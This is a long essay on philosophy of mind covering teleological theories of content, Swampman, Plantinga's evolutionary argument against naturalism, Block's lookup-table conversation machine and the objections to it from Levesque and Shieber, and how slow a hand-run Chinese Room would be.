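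But Richard Dawkins had described living bodies as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argued that we stand to our genes roughly as the robot stands to you, so our intentionality is derived too. It comes from natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. Dennett welcomed this result because it explains meaning by a process that has none. He also drew the unpopular conclusion that a person has no special authority about what her own thoughts mean, just as the coin tester has none about what Q means.

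The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was broadly on Dennett's side, thought the coin tester was a bad example. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he pointed out that the owners' wishes concern what the machine is currently for, while an animal's traits were selected in the past. Unlike with people, we would also lose nothing by saying that the coin tester never makes errors. And people credited one another with beliefs for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection.

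Bennett thought we could identify many errors from behaviour alone. He imagined an animal that catches flies and occasionally catches a piece of windblown bark. If it also has other ways of getting flies, but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we can reasonably say it wanted a fly and mistook the bark for one. The frog would do badly on this test because it has only one way of catching flies, triggered by a single kind of stimulus. Bennett saw no reason to explain such behaviour by beliefs.

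He still gave evolution a role. Suppose an animal has run, swum and climbed to get food. We expect it to dig for food too, but this is reasonable only if its past successes were not a coincidence. Either natural selection or the animal's own learning could make them more than a coincidence.

In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied that he had deliberately chosen a device so simple that nobody would disagree about it. He was challenging his opponents to say what feature of more complicated systems gives their states a meaning independent of any larger purpose, and he didn't think Bennett had done so.

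### Searle and Nanay object

Searle answered that challenge by appealing to consciousness. He held that a thirsty woman's desire is a desire for water whatever natural selection did to her ancestors. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he also argued that functions exist only relative to somebody's values. Hearts cause blood to circulate, but we call this their function because we value survival. If we cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, we would say that hearts were for thumping. On this view, natural selection can't give a frog's signal a function, so it can't give the signal a meaning.

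Searle may be right about the word "function", but the theory doesn't need the word. Hearts that pumped left more copies of themselves than hearts that didn't, and the pumping was the reason. This would be true even if everyone valued hearts for their thumping instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that defenders of these theories regard claims about functions as descriptions that imply nothing about what ought to happen.

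The Encyclopedia also says that these theories don't usually try to explain how we grasp meanings or become conscious of them. Searle would regard this as the whole question, because he thought content requires consciousness. Those who separate content from consciousness can say that the frog's signal is about food without deciding whether the frog experiences anything.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues instead that Dennett misunderstood how natural selection works. A programmer's design is enough to explain what a computer's states are for. Dennett needs natural selection to explain what our own states are for, and Nanay doubts that it can.

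He draws partly on Sober, who holds that selection only eliminates. Suppose a frog has two offspring. A mutation gives the daughter a better retina, while the son lacks it and starves. The daughter passes her retina on to a daughter of her own, who would have had it even if her uncle had lived. Mutation and inheritance explain the granddaughter's retina, and her uncle's death seems to explain nothing about it.

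Neander replied that selection can explain traits when changes accumulate. Suppose a still better retina needs a second mutation, which occurs in one in 100,000 births. If ten frogs in each generation carry the first mutation, a frog with both will be born about once every 10,000 generations. After selection spreads the first mutation to 10,000 frogs in each generation, a frog with both will be born about once every ten generations. So the deaths of frogs that lacked the first mutation help to explain why there are frogs with both. Nanay calls the dispute unsettled, and he grants that Dennett needs to explain only why a trait is present in a population.

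Nanay's main objection is that the explanation is circular. On this account, the frog's signal has a function because earlier signals of the same type were useful, so we need a way to tell which signals are of the same type. Grouping them by function would assume what we wanted to explain. Grouping them by shape fails because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent isn't enough by itself either, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is a different type of thing. We could count only recent ancestors, but the eagle's eye is the same type of thing as the amphibian's eye, which is just as old as the foreleg. Nanay argues that we can't specify how recent the ancestors must be without mentioning functions again.

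Neander and Alex Rosenberg answered this charge in 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They suggest tracing the line of ancestors and cutting it wherever selection for a particular effect started or stopped. The line from foreleg to wing has a cut where selection for flight began, while the line of eyes has no such cut because eyes were selected for seeing throughout. We can make these cuts from the history alone, without knowing the function beforehand.

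This answer seems good enough to defend the claim that the frog's signal has meaning. Nanay is still right that natural selection, unlike a programmer, has no plan, so "derived" means something weaker when Dennett applies it to us. Nanay adds that his argument doesn't show that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

### How exact is the frog's signal?

Dennett and Millikan both trace content to natural selection, but they disagree about how definite it is. Dennett thought that finding out what a part of an organism is for is like interpreting a text whose author left no notes. In his view, if two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct, and the same is true of interpretations of what a person believes.

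His view owes much to W. V. Quine, who thought that the meaning of each sentence depends on its connections with many others. A translator could therefore reinterpret a whole language by changing many meanings at once, and still fit the speakers' behaviour equally well. Millikan replies that natural selection can't be reinterpreted in this way, because it has no beliefs or inferences and so no network of meanings. There is only a history of what helped which animals to reproduce, and missing evidence about that history doesn't make what happened any less definite.

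She allows for a more limited indeterminacy. The peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and a signal might similarly be a compromise between two uses that need slightly different information. A frog's signal may be vague about whether it concerns flies or protein, but this vagueness doesn't spread to whatever else the frog represents.

Millikan and Dennett would both leave undecided whether the frog's state means "fly" or "food", so their disagreement matters little in the frog's case. It matters more for people. Millikan expects most of our thoughts to have fairly definite contents when our brains are working in the conditions for which selection shaped them. Dennett would say that our thoughts are as definite as the best interpretation of us, and that nobody should expect more.

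### Swampman and the mutants

If content depends on history, the states of a creature without a history should have no content. Donald Davidson described such a creature in a 1987 thought experiment. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by its words.

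Many people think this is absurd, since Swampman would answer any question as well as Davidson. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* tries to weaken that reaction by moving him to another planet, where the inhabitants speak a different language or don't even look human. People who credit Swampman with thoughts would then have trouble deciding which thoughts he has, although the paper agrees that he would have some, or soon would. Millikan is not much interested in the case. She thinks that nothing has ever behaved rationally, even briefly, without natural selection somewhere in its history. If we did find such an accident, we would have no good reason to expect it to go on behaving rationally.

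Suppose, though, that the lightning produces a whole pond of frogs. They catch flies as well as other frogs do, but they have no ancestors. On Millikan's theory their signals therefore have no content yet, so a frog that swallows a pellet is not mistaken. When the frogs breed, some of the young have faulty retinas, miss most of the flies and leave few offspring. After enough generations, the frogs have good retinas because such retinas helped their ancestors catch food. On Millikan's theory their signals now mean "food", even though a good retina works exactly as it did on the day of the lightning.

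Learning might give an animal's states meaning within its own lifetime, rather than over generations. Dretske thought that a newly built machine could acquire original intentionality through its own experience, though it could not have any when first switched on.

Unlike Swampman, the mutant in the mutation story has parents. It inherits most of its body, including its eyes, from ancestors in whom the same parts did the same work, so only its new machinery lacks a function at first. But some of its descendants will be born with damaged versions of that machinery. They will mistake enemies for friends or fail to find food, and will leave fewer children than the other mutants. The machinery will then persist because it tracks enemies, friends and food, which is all that Millikan's theory requires. The mutants don't need any advantage over people with minds for this to happen.

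Millikan allows selection to act on words and customs as well as genes. No gene has spread because it helped its carriers track hamburgers, but a mutant child would learn the word "hamburger" from people who used it successfully.

If these theories are right, a lineage that relies on such inner states to cope with the world can't last without those states acquiring content. The evolutionary argument depends on the assumption that creatures could behave as we do without understanding anything. If understanding means having states with content, that might be true of a creature newly created by a lightning strike, but not of its distant descendants. It might still be true of all of them if understanding requires consciousness, since nothing in this account requires the frogs to feel hungry.

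### Does it matter what a frog believes?

The lightning frogs' retinas worked the same way before and after their signals acquired meaning, so the meaning seems to have no effect on what a frog does. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga built an argument on a similar doubt about whether content affects behavior.

If materialism is true, a belief is a structure in the brain that has neural properties and content. Law (2012), in *Plantinga's evolutionary argument*, quotes Plantinga as saying that a belief with the same neural properties but different content would have had the same effect on behaviour. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it could not select beliefs for their content. Plantinga gives the example of a frog that catches a fly. The frog would survive just as well whether it believed that little black things are good to eat or that catching the right one would turn it into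 a prince.

*Evolution versus Naturalism*, one of Plantinga's own statements of the argument, calls a faculty such as memory or perception reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs it produces are true. Let R be the claim that our faculties are reliable, N naturalism, which says roughly that there is no God or anything like God, and E the claim that we evolved. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Naturalism Defeated*, a review of a book of essays on the argument, its main premise is that

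P(R | N & E) is low or inscrutable.

Suppose that selection leaves each belief as likely to be false as true, and that we are reliable only if at least three-quarters of our beliefs are true. With 100 independent beliefs, the chance that we are reliable is about 3 in 10 million. Plantinga, who was arguing against naturalism and not evolution, concluded that anyone who accepts both has a reason to distrust all her beliefs, including those two.

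Law replies that we can't pair contents with brain structures as we please. If a structure in a man's brain makes him walk five miles south whenever he wants water, it could hardly be the belief that there is water five miles north. If there are conceptual links of this kind between what a belief does and what it is about, the man will find water only if it is where he believes it to be. Selection for successful behaviour will then tend to favour true beliefs, even if content itself has no effects.

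Teleological theories tie meaning more closely to natural selection. For Millikan, the frog's signal means whatever had to be there for the flick of the tongue to succeed, so it cannot be about anything irrelevant to that success.

Dretske's theory also suggests why content can matter without triggering anything. A coin tester responds to a quarter's size and weight, so a perfect counterfeit would affect it in the same way. Engineers built the tester to accept coins of that size and weight because quarters are legal tender, but being legal tender has no effect on how the tester responds to a coin. Similarly, the link between the frog's signal and food explains why frogs have nerves that connect this signal to the tongue, although the link itself doesn't push the tongue out.

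In *Against "Sensible" Naturalism* (Internet Infidels, 2007), Plantinga allowed for the sake of argument that beliefs affect behaviour through their content. He still denied that true content would do better than false content. This is hard to accept for a belief about where a fly is, because an animal that aims its tongue at the wrong place won't catch the fly.

Plantinga's doubts about reliability are stronger where mistakes do little harm. If the benefit of catching a fly is fifty times the effort of a tongue flick, a frog gains by snapping at anything with more than a 2% chance of being a fly. Selection could then favour a frog whose signals are nearly always false. The signals would still mean "food", because they persisted through their rare successes. Reliability is also harder to explain for beliefs about remote subjects such as naturalism, which our ancestors could get wrong without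 going hungry. People have to support these beliefs with evidence and argument, and natural selection does not guarantee that their conclusions are true.

None of this supports the claim that the mutants' states have no content at all. Plantinga argued that evolved creatures might have mostly false beliefs, and a false belief has to be about something. A frog that ate flies because it expected them to turn it into a prince would be wrong about flies, but its states would still have meaning.

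## Could a table of stored answers hold a conversation?

A creature that got all its behaviour by looking up each situation in a list of ready-made responses would not need inner states that track food, friends or enemies. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds conversations in this way. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had briefly mentioned such a machine in 1956, but Block specified every step of its operation, whereas Searle had left the workings of his rule book vague. None of the steps in Block's machine looks anything like thinking.

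### Aunt Bertha's replies

Two people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour typed conversations is finite. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined a large team of programmers who list all these conversations and keep the ones in which the machine's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might use those that one particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

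The programmers can save space by storing just one reply to each thing the judge might say. What the machine has typed so far then depends entirely on what the judge has typed, so the list needs to record only the judge's side, as McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out. A few lines of it might look like this:

| What the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
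|---|---|
| "Did you have lunch?" | "I ordered a hamburger, but it came burned." |
| "Did you have lunch?" + "Did you eat it?" | "No, I walked out." |
| "Is it raining?" | "It wasn't when I came in." |
| "Is it raining?" + "Did you eat it?" | "Eat what?" |

If the judge asks about lunch and then asks "Did you eat it?", the machine replies that it walked out. If the judge asks the same question after talking about the rain, the machine gives a puzzled reply. The machine seems to remember the conversation and to know what "it" refers to, but only because its table has a separate entry for every conversation history.

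A convincing list would have to store pauses as well. McDermott considers a judge who asks Aunt Bertha to add 347 and 702, and then divide 40,803 by 203. She would presumably take longer over the division, and a judge would be suspicious of a machine that didn't. Each reply therefore needs a stored time for typing each character. The machine also can't discuss today's news if the programmers finished last year. Block replied that people can be intelligent without following the news, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years.

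### The intelligence of a toaster

Block argued against the view that being intelligent, in the sense of having any thought or reason at all, is just being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine can do this for an hour, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced, a view he called psychologism.

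Block accepted that intelligent creatures could work differently from us. Suppose we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then find that their minds process information quite differently from ours. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His view rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, including looking up every answer.

A chess example supports him. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and continues this way. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own ability.

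Block thought the machine was unintelligent because searching a list is too elementary a process. In a footnote, he denied that the reason was its second-hand replies. He thought the machine would be just as stupid if the tape had come together by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He admitted that he couldn't say how much richer a process intelligence requires. One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, accounts for its lack of intelligence.

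Block noticed that a person could do the machine's job by memorising responses in Chinese while understanding only English. A list of such responses, if one could exist, would suit Searle's argument well as the rule book. Few people would expect the man to learn Chinese from it, and the systems reply would lose much of its appeal, because it is hard to believe that a man and a very long list together understand Chinese.

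### Counting the conversations

Block roughly estimated the size of his list. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences. Block arbitrarily supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

A better estimate accounts for how predictable English is. Nearly all of the roughly 10¹⁴³¹ possible strings of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, are gibberish. Readers can often guess the next letter of a real text, and Shannon estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. On that estimate there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, plausible conversations of 1,000 characters (about 200 words). The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store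 about 10²²¹ conversations.

Storing only one reply to each remark doesn't shorten the list enough. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, the list still needs 2⁵⁰⁰ lines, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. A list with one line for every atom in the observable universe would cover only the judge's first 266 characters, or about 53 words. Even these figures are too low, because they assume the judge types ordinary English. If she typed nonsense, Aunt Bertha would respond, so the list needs replies to nonsense too.

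Block suggested limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has only 850 words. But even if the judge uses only five-word sentences, and only one in a million strings of five Basic English words makes sense, she has more than 400 million sentences to choose from each time. After ten sentences, there are about 3 × 10⁸⁶ possible histories, again more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

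Descartes saw the problem in the seventeenth century. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing test*, he argued that a machine needs a specific arrangement of its organs for each action, whereas reason can deal with any situation. He concluded that it was for all practical purposes impossible for a machine to have enough organs to act as we do in every situation life presents. This is a good argument against a machine like Block's, but it fails against one that uses the same few parts in many combinations.

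### Twenty numbers on a sheet of paper

Addition makes the difference between these two kinds of machine easy to see. Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) replaces the Chinese Room with a Summation Room, whose occupant doesn't know how to add. People hand him a sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back their sum.

Levesque first gave him a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. He uses the first number on the sheet to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until the twentieth leads him to a number, which he copies onto a slip of paper. Nobody would say that he is adding. But the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, as Levesque assumed, which is far more than the usual estimate, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A partial book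 would be useless, because even with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque considered about the limit of what anyone could build, the chance that it contained a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

A second book produces the sums with only a few pages of instructions. It contains a ten-by-ten table of what we would recognise as the sums of single digits, and tells the man how to use it to work down the right-hand column while keeping a running total. If the total is 97, he writes down 7 and carries the 9 to the next column. All ten columns take about 600 look-ups. He may never have heard of addition, and the digits could be unfamiliar shapes to him. Levesque says that a man who memorises this book can add, just as Bob can speak Alice's first language without knowing that French is her first language.

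Whether someone is adding depends on how he uses stored sums, not on how many he has memorised. Levesque also imagined a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A man who uses it to add twenty numbers still has to combine the stored results and handle the carries. Levesque counts this as addition, done by someone who treats ten digits at a time as we treat one. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a single look-up would be enough, and Levesque would not count that as adding. A method of addition takes numbers apart and puts the results back together, so it extends easily to longer numbers and longer lists.

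Levesque claims that every book small enough to exist would contain such a method, and that we would call it addition however odd it looked. He doesn't prove this, and clever methods can be surprising. In 1962 Karatsuba and Ofman published a way of multiplying two n-digit numbers that takes on the order of n^1.58 steps, where the school method takes n². For numbers with 1,000 digits, that is roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million. It looks quite unlike what children learn, but it is still multiplication. (Neural networks that learn arithmetic can also arrive at unfamiliar methods.)

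### From sums to Chinese

Searle said that he could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. Levesque replies that this depends on the book. Searle would learn Chinese from a Chinese-English manual with plenty of examples, though only as a second language, but he would learn none from a list of answers. Levesque argues that no such list could exist. The Summation Room only has to give a 12-character answer to a 200-character message, and even that is too complicated to fake with a list. A long conversation that could be about anything must be harder. A working book would need instructions for breaking sentences into parts, combining the results, and keeping a record of what the two people had already said.

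This seems right, and it means that a man who had memorised such a book would have gained the ability to reply to Chinese sentences that nobody who wrote it had thought of. In the functional sense, he would have learned some Chinese, or at least the system he now contained would understand some.

The existence of a compact method for conversation doesn't show that the man following it would know what he was talking about. The man who adds with unfamiliar shapes can write the shapes for 12 when he is given the shapes for 7 and 5. But if he sees seven sheep in one field and five in another, he can't use his method to work out the total, because he doesn't know which shape goes with seven sheep. We still say that he can add, since adding is what his method does. But someone who couldn't connect the Chinese word for "sheep" with any sheep would lack something that most of us expect of a person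 who understands the word.

Searle also never claimed that the rule book was a list. Schank's program worked from a general script. The program that simulates a Chinese speaker's brain would be enormous, but it would not double in size with every extra character of conversation. This leaves open whether a man could run it by hand quickly enough to hold a conversation. Levesque has therefore shown that one kind of rule book is impossible, but Searle's argument does not depend on that kind.

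### Less than a minute

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that a judge in a Turing test can quickly rule out a table of stored answers, even though she can't open the machine.

Passing one test proves little, since a monkey at a typewriter might produce sensible replies by luck. To address this, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of something by answering questions the other chooses at random, with a small chance of error. Shieber compared this to throwing darts randomly at a black board with a red patch. If 75 out of 100 darts hit the patch, it probably covers at least half of the board. The chance of being misled is about 1 in 500, and with 1,000 darts it falls to about 1 in 10²⁷. In the same way, a machine that replies sensibly in three-quarters of a large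 random sample of conversations can almost certainly do so in at least half of all possible conversations.

A machine needs very little memory to store replies for the sample. But the judge chooses the sample after the programmers have finished, so the programmers would have to store replies for at least half of everything she might say. Half of 2⁶⁷⁰ is 2⁶⁶⁹, so letting the machine fail half the time saves it only one character.

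Shieber then asked how much any machine could store. He supposed that every region of space as small as physics allows, about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, holds one bit. The observable universe would then hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. A list of that size could cover conversations of only about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk at normal speed. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more, the list would cover less than five minutes.

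In 2014 he shortened the limit further, in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. A list that filled the universe would be no use in conversation, because even at the speed of light a reply from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. If replies must arrive before the test is over, the machine can hold a conversation of at most about 27 seconds, because the list needed for a longer one would be too big to search in time. Physicists who work on quantum gravity think that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area and not its volume, which cuts the limit to about 18 seconds. A more realistic machine, with a radius of one mile and a terabit stored in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. Shieber argues that such short conversations don't count as Turing tests.

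The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2024) proposes a rule limiting the machine to roughly as much memory as a human being, give or take a factor of ten. If a person can remember 10¹⁵ bits, which is only a guess, the machine may have 10¹⁶. Its list of stored answers would then run out after the judge had typed about 53 characters.

Scott Aaronson concluded from such arguments in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that anyone who says no machine could ever talk as we do must be making a claim about the resources it would need. Philosophers have usually asked what machines could do in principle, and in principle a list of stored answers could handle any conversation of a fixed length. Computer scientists distinguish resources that grow polynomially with the length n of a problem, as n² does, from those that grow exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. When n is 1,000, n² is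 a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. The distinction is rough, since n¹⁰⁰ would also be hopeless in practice, but it separates Levesque's pamphlet from his impossible book.

### Block's reply

Block had expected the objection about size and replied that it didn't matter. People who define intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly are making a claim about what the word means, so one coherent description of an unintelligent machine with that ability refutes them, even if nobody could build it. Searle used the same kind of argument against strong AI.

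Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible. If matter is infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, the tapes might fit inside a human head. Electron-sized creatures could record them for us if we agreed to put the lumps of matter their enemies live on into a particle accelerator. Shieber answers that the limit set by surface area holds however finely matter divides. This defeats Block's suggestion, but his main argument doesn't depend on that suggestion.

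Dennett had raised a better objection when Block presented the argument at a conference in 1978. He proposed that intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the amount of searching. Block thought this conceded his point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine. He also thought the condition was unclear, since his own machine might meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, while human beings might fail it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

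Shieber's calculation removes most of the first difficulty, because the list would become too large to store within a minute of conversation. Block is still right that a storage limit is a condition on what is inside the machine. But the judge can now check this condition without looking inside, by relying on some physics and asking enough randomly chosen questions. Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and says he has defended the Turing test only against this one objection.

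Block gives a good reason to deny that sensible conversation is intelligence by definition. Levesque and Shieber have shown that no fluent speaker we meet will be relying on a table of stored answers. After five minutes with a machine, a judge can be confident that it is doing more than looking up its replies, but she still doesn't know whether it understands them.

A limit on size would not exclude every machine Block had in mind. He described one computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and another that calculates the state of every neuron. These might simulate a year of conversation with the same equipment they need for an hour. He said they were "arguably" unintelligent, though he gave only part of an argument. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that the claim went too far.

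### Is the list really stupid?

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, doubted whether even the list was a clear case. He thought philosophers had focused on the simple lookup program when they should have considered the list as a whole, an argument that resembles the systems reply.

Suppose scientists write a compact program that models a human mind, and we are willing to say it thinks. Programmers often make a program faster by working out some results in advance and storing them. In principle, an automatic procedure could keep doing this until only a list of stored results remained, and nobody would have to imagine Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott argues that we should ascribe to the optimised program whatever mental states we ascribe to the original. It would be just as intelligent, but it could run for only an hour because the list ends there.

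Levesque's two books make this hard to accept. Somebody could produce the first book by applying the second to every possible sheet of numbers and recording the sums. The first would then be an optimised version of the second, but a man who looks up a sum in it still isn't adding, because its author has already done the adding. Likewise, if a programmer ran the model of a mind on every possible conversation and stored the answers, the thinking would seem to have happened beforehand.

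McDermott's argument is better at showing that there is no obvious place to draw the line between working out answers and looking them up. Levesque's man with the device stores a vast number of sums and still adds. We could let him store the sums of three numbers, then four, until he had nothing left to combine, and it isn't clear at which step he would stop adding. The same is true of a program that replaces its reasoning with stored results a little at a time. By McDermott's own account, almost everyone who hears Block's argument agrees with its conclusion. But that conclusion is about a machine that only looks up answers, and any machine we could build would store some results and work out others.

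### A list for an animal

Block extended his machine to a robot that looks up every movement. He argued that an intelligent creature could have eyes that work like film cameras and send its brain pictures made of black and white dots. It could then see only a finite number of things in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. Even a single picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

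The mutant in the story about natural selection could not inherit such a list. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, so it can hold about six billion bits. Even if an animal's whole life consisted of yes-or-no signals and responses, a list in a genome that size would be full after about thirty signals. A brain could store more, but something would have to fill in the entries. Natural selection can correct a response only if some ancestors met the situation and did badly, and most conversations contain sentences that nobody's ancestors heard.

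Short lists can work well where situations repeat. A frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving is close to having a list with one entry, and it eats well enough when those things are insects rather than lead pellets. People who talk, trade and quarrel meet new situations every day. A mutant that kept up with them without understanding anything would need a compact method, and the arguments about lists do not show whether one exists.

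## Is the room Searle describes too slow or too simple to work?

A compact method for conversation could fit in a book, but the man in the room would still have to carry it out by hand. In "Fast Thinking", Dennett argued that speed is part of intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it before the situation changes will not survive for long, however good its program is.

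He meant speed relative to the surroundings. If everything that mattered to us happened a hundred times more slowly, our brains could slow down by the same factor and we would lose nothing. But an animal with such a slow brain would be helpless in our world.

Dennett illustrated this with *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Somebody had objected that nothing flat could be intelligent, because a brain needs many connections, and even five points on a flat surface can't all be wired to one another without two wires crossing. Dennett replied that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. Given enough time, a flat brain could compute anything ours can, but it would be too slow to cope with our world. He thought it was no accident that our brains use all three dimensions. He made the same point about computers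 that do one thing at a time. In principle they can compute whatever any other computer can, but he thought only a machine with millions of channels working at once, as in the brain, could recognise patterns and search memories quickly enough.

Dennett doubted that electronics would ever be fast enough. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100,000 times as many as the best parallel machines of the 1980s. Dennett suggested that even this estimate might be far too low, because each neuron might be a tiny computer that uses its enzymes to process information. A chip that simulated the neuron would then have to keep up with molecules much smaller and faster than the chip's own parts. Another neuroscientist, Rodolfo Llinás, told him that neurons could not exploit the speed of their molecules, because a nerve impulse is vastly larger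 than anything a single molecule does, and slowly building up the molecule's signal would waste all the time saved. Dennett conceded that his suggestion was "inconclusive at best, and very likely forlorn", but he still bet that only an organic brain could control a robot as clever as C-3PO.

Dennett doubted that electronic computers could keep up with the world, but for conversation his forecast has turned out to be wrong. Language models running on chips such as the Nvidia H100 often produce sensible answers faster than people can read them. A single H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, which is Sejnowski's figure for the whole brain. The match doesn't show that the chip equals a brain, because nobody knows how many of its operations would do the work of one neuron.

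The bet about C-3PO is harder to settle. Computers now drive taxis through city traffic, but driving is only one skill. Dennett also allowed for an organic brain that controlled the robot from a distance, and human staff advise some of these taxis by radio when they get stuck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Thagard thinks that self-driving cars have refuted the Chinese Room argument. This seems wrong, because Searle allowed that a robot could do everything we do and have no mind. Losing the bet would not damage Dennett's philosophy either. He held that a computer with the right program has a mind if it runs fast enough to control a body, and faster chips make it more likely that such a computer can exist.

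### A reply worked out by hand

We can estimate how slow the room would be if its rule book were a language model. A language model is a program that writes text one word-piece at a time, where a word-piece is a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, which are numbers that its training has fixed, and uses all of them for every word-piece. It multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two steps per parameter, or 200 billion steps per word-piece. A man who does one step per second and never sleeps will take

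2 × 10¹¹ seconds ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 6,300 years

to produce one word-piece.

Suppose someone asks the man in the room in Chinese whether he ate his hamburger, and the right reply is "No, I walked out." He has to do about the same amount of arithmetic for each word-piece of the question and the answer. If the two have ten word-pieces in total, he needs about 63,000 years, roughly as long as people have lived in Australia. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes he can multiply two long numbers in a second, which hardly anyone can do.

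His rule book would be large, but it could exist. With 1,000 numbers on a page and 500 pages in a volume, it would fill 200,000 volumes, about as many as a modest university library holds. If all eight billion people on Earth helped him, each doing one step per second, and they somehow divided the work perfectly, they would produce a word-piece every 25 seconds.

A creature that thought as slowly as the man in the room would die in a fire even if someone shouted "Fire!", because it would take thousands of years to process the word. Natural selection would eliminate it for behaving differently from us, whether or not it understood anything. The room worked by hand is therefore not a behavioural duplicate of a Chinese speaker, and it can't serve as the mutant in the evolutionary argument. But this rules out only a slow way of running the program. A few modern chips can do the same 200 billion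 steps in a small fraction of a second, and a creature with equally fast tissue could escape the fire.

The calculation doesn't show that the room fails to understand. People who play chess by post may take three days over a move, and they understand the game no less for it. The calculation also doesn't show that a fast computer understands, since the computer performs the same steps and reaches the same reply. Dennett denied that speed above some critical level has a mysterious effect. He compared two machines running the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. He was willing to call only the fast one a mind, because only it could guide a body through the world. He added that slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, if that made sense. So if the man's visitors lived as slowly as he works,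 Dennett should say that the room has a mind. Searle would still say that it has none, so their disagreement isn't really about speed.

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, considered an even slower machine, which takes one step every 1,000 years and lies in pieces for the other 999. If running the right program is enough for a conscious experience, this machine will have the experience, though it may take billions of years. Maudlin found this exceedingly odd but could not turn the oddness into a rational objection. He had a different reason for rejecting the theory that running the right program is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

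### What time is it?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami raised a different problem about time in *A note on the Chinese Room* (1993). He argued that Searle's room is impossible because the man could not correctly answer questions like "What is the time?", which any genuine Chinese speaker must be able to do. Ben-Yami considered several ways of giving the room this ability and concluded that each would also give it understanding.

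A Chinese speaker locked in a room without a clock or a window couldn't tell the time either. She would say she didn't know, and nobody would doubt that she understood the question. The rule book could produce the same reply. But she would know roughly how long she had been there and would notice if a week passed between two questions. A room that kept no track of time would get such things wrong, and a questioner could discover this by waiting between questions. Ben-Yami is therefore right that the room needs some connection with the present.

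Computers have clocks, so the obvious remedy is to give the man one. A rule could tell him to look at it whenever certain squiggles arrive, then copy out the squiggles listed next to the hour. After a few days he would probably guess what the question means, and so learn a little Chinese. The philosopher Tim Crane, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly thinks that if Searle memorised the rules and began to act among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols mean. But in both cases he would be learning from the clock or the people, and nobody disputes that he could learn that way.

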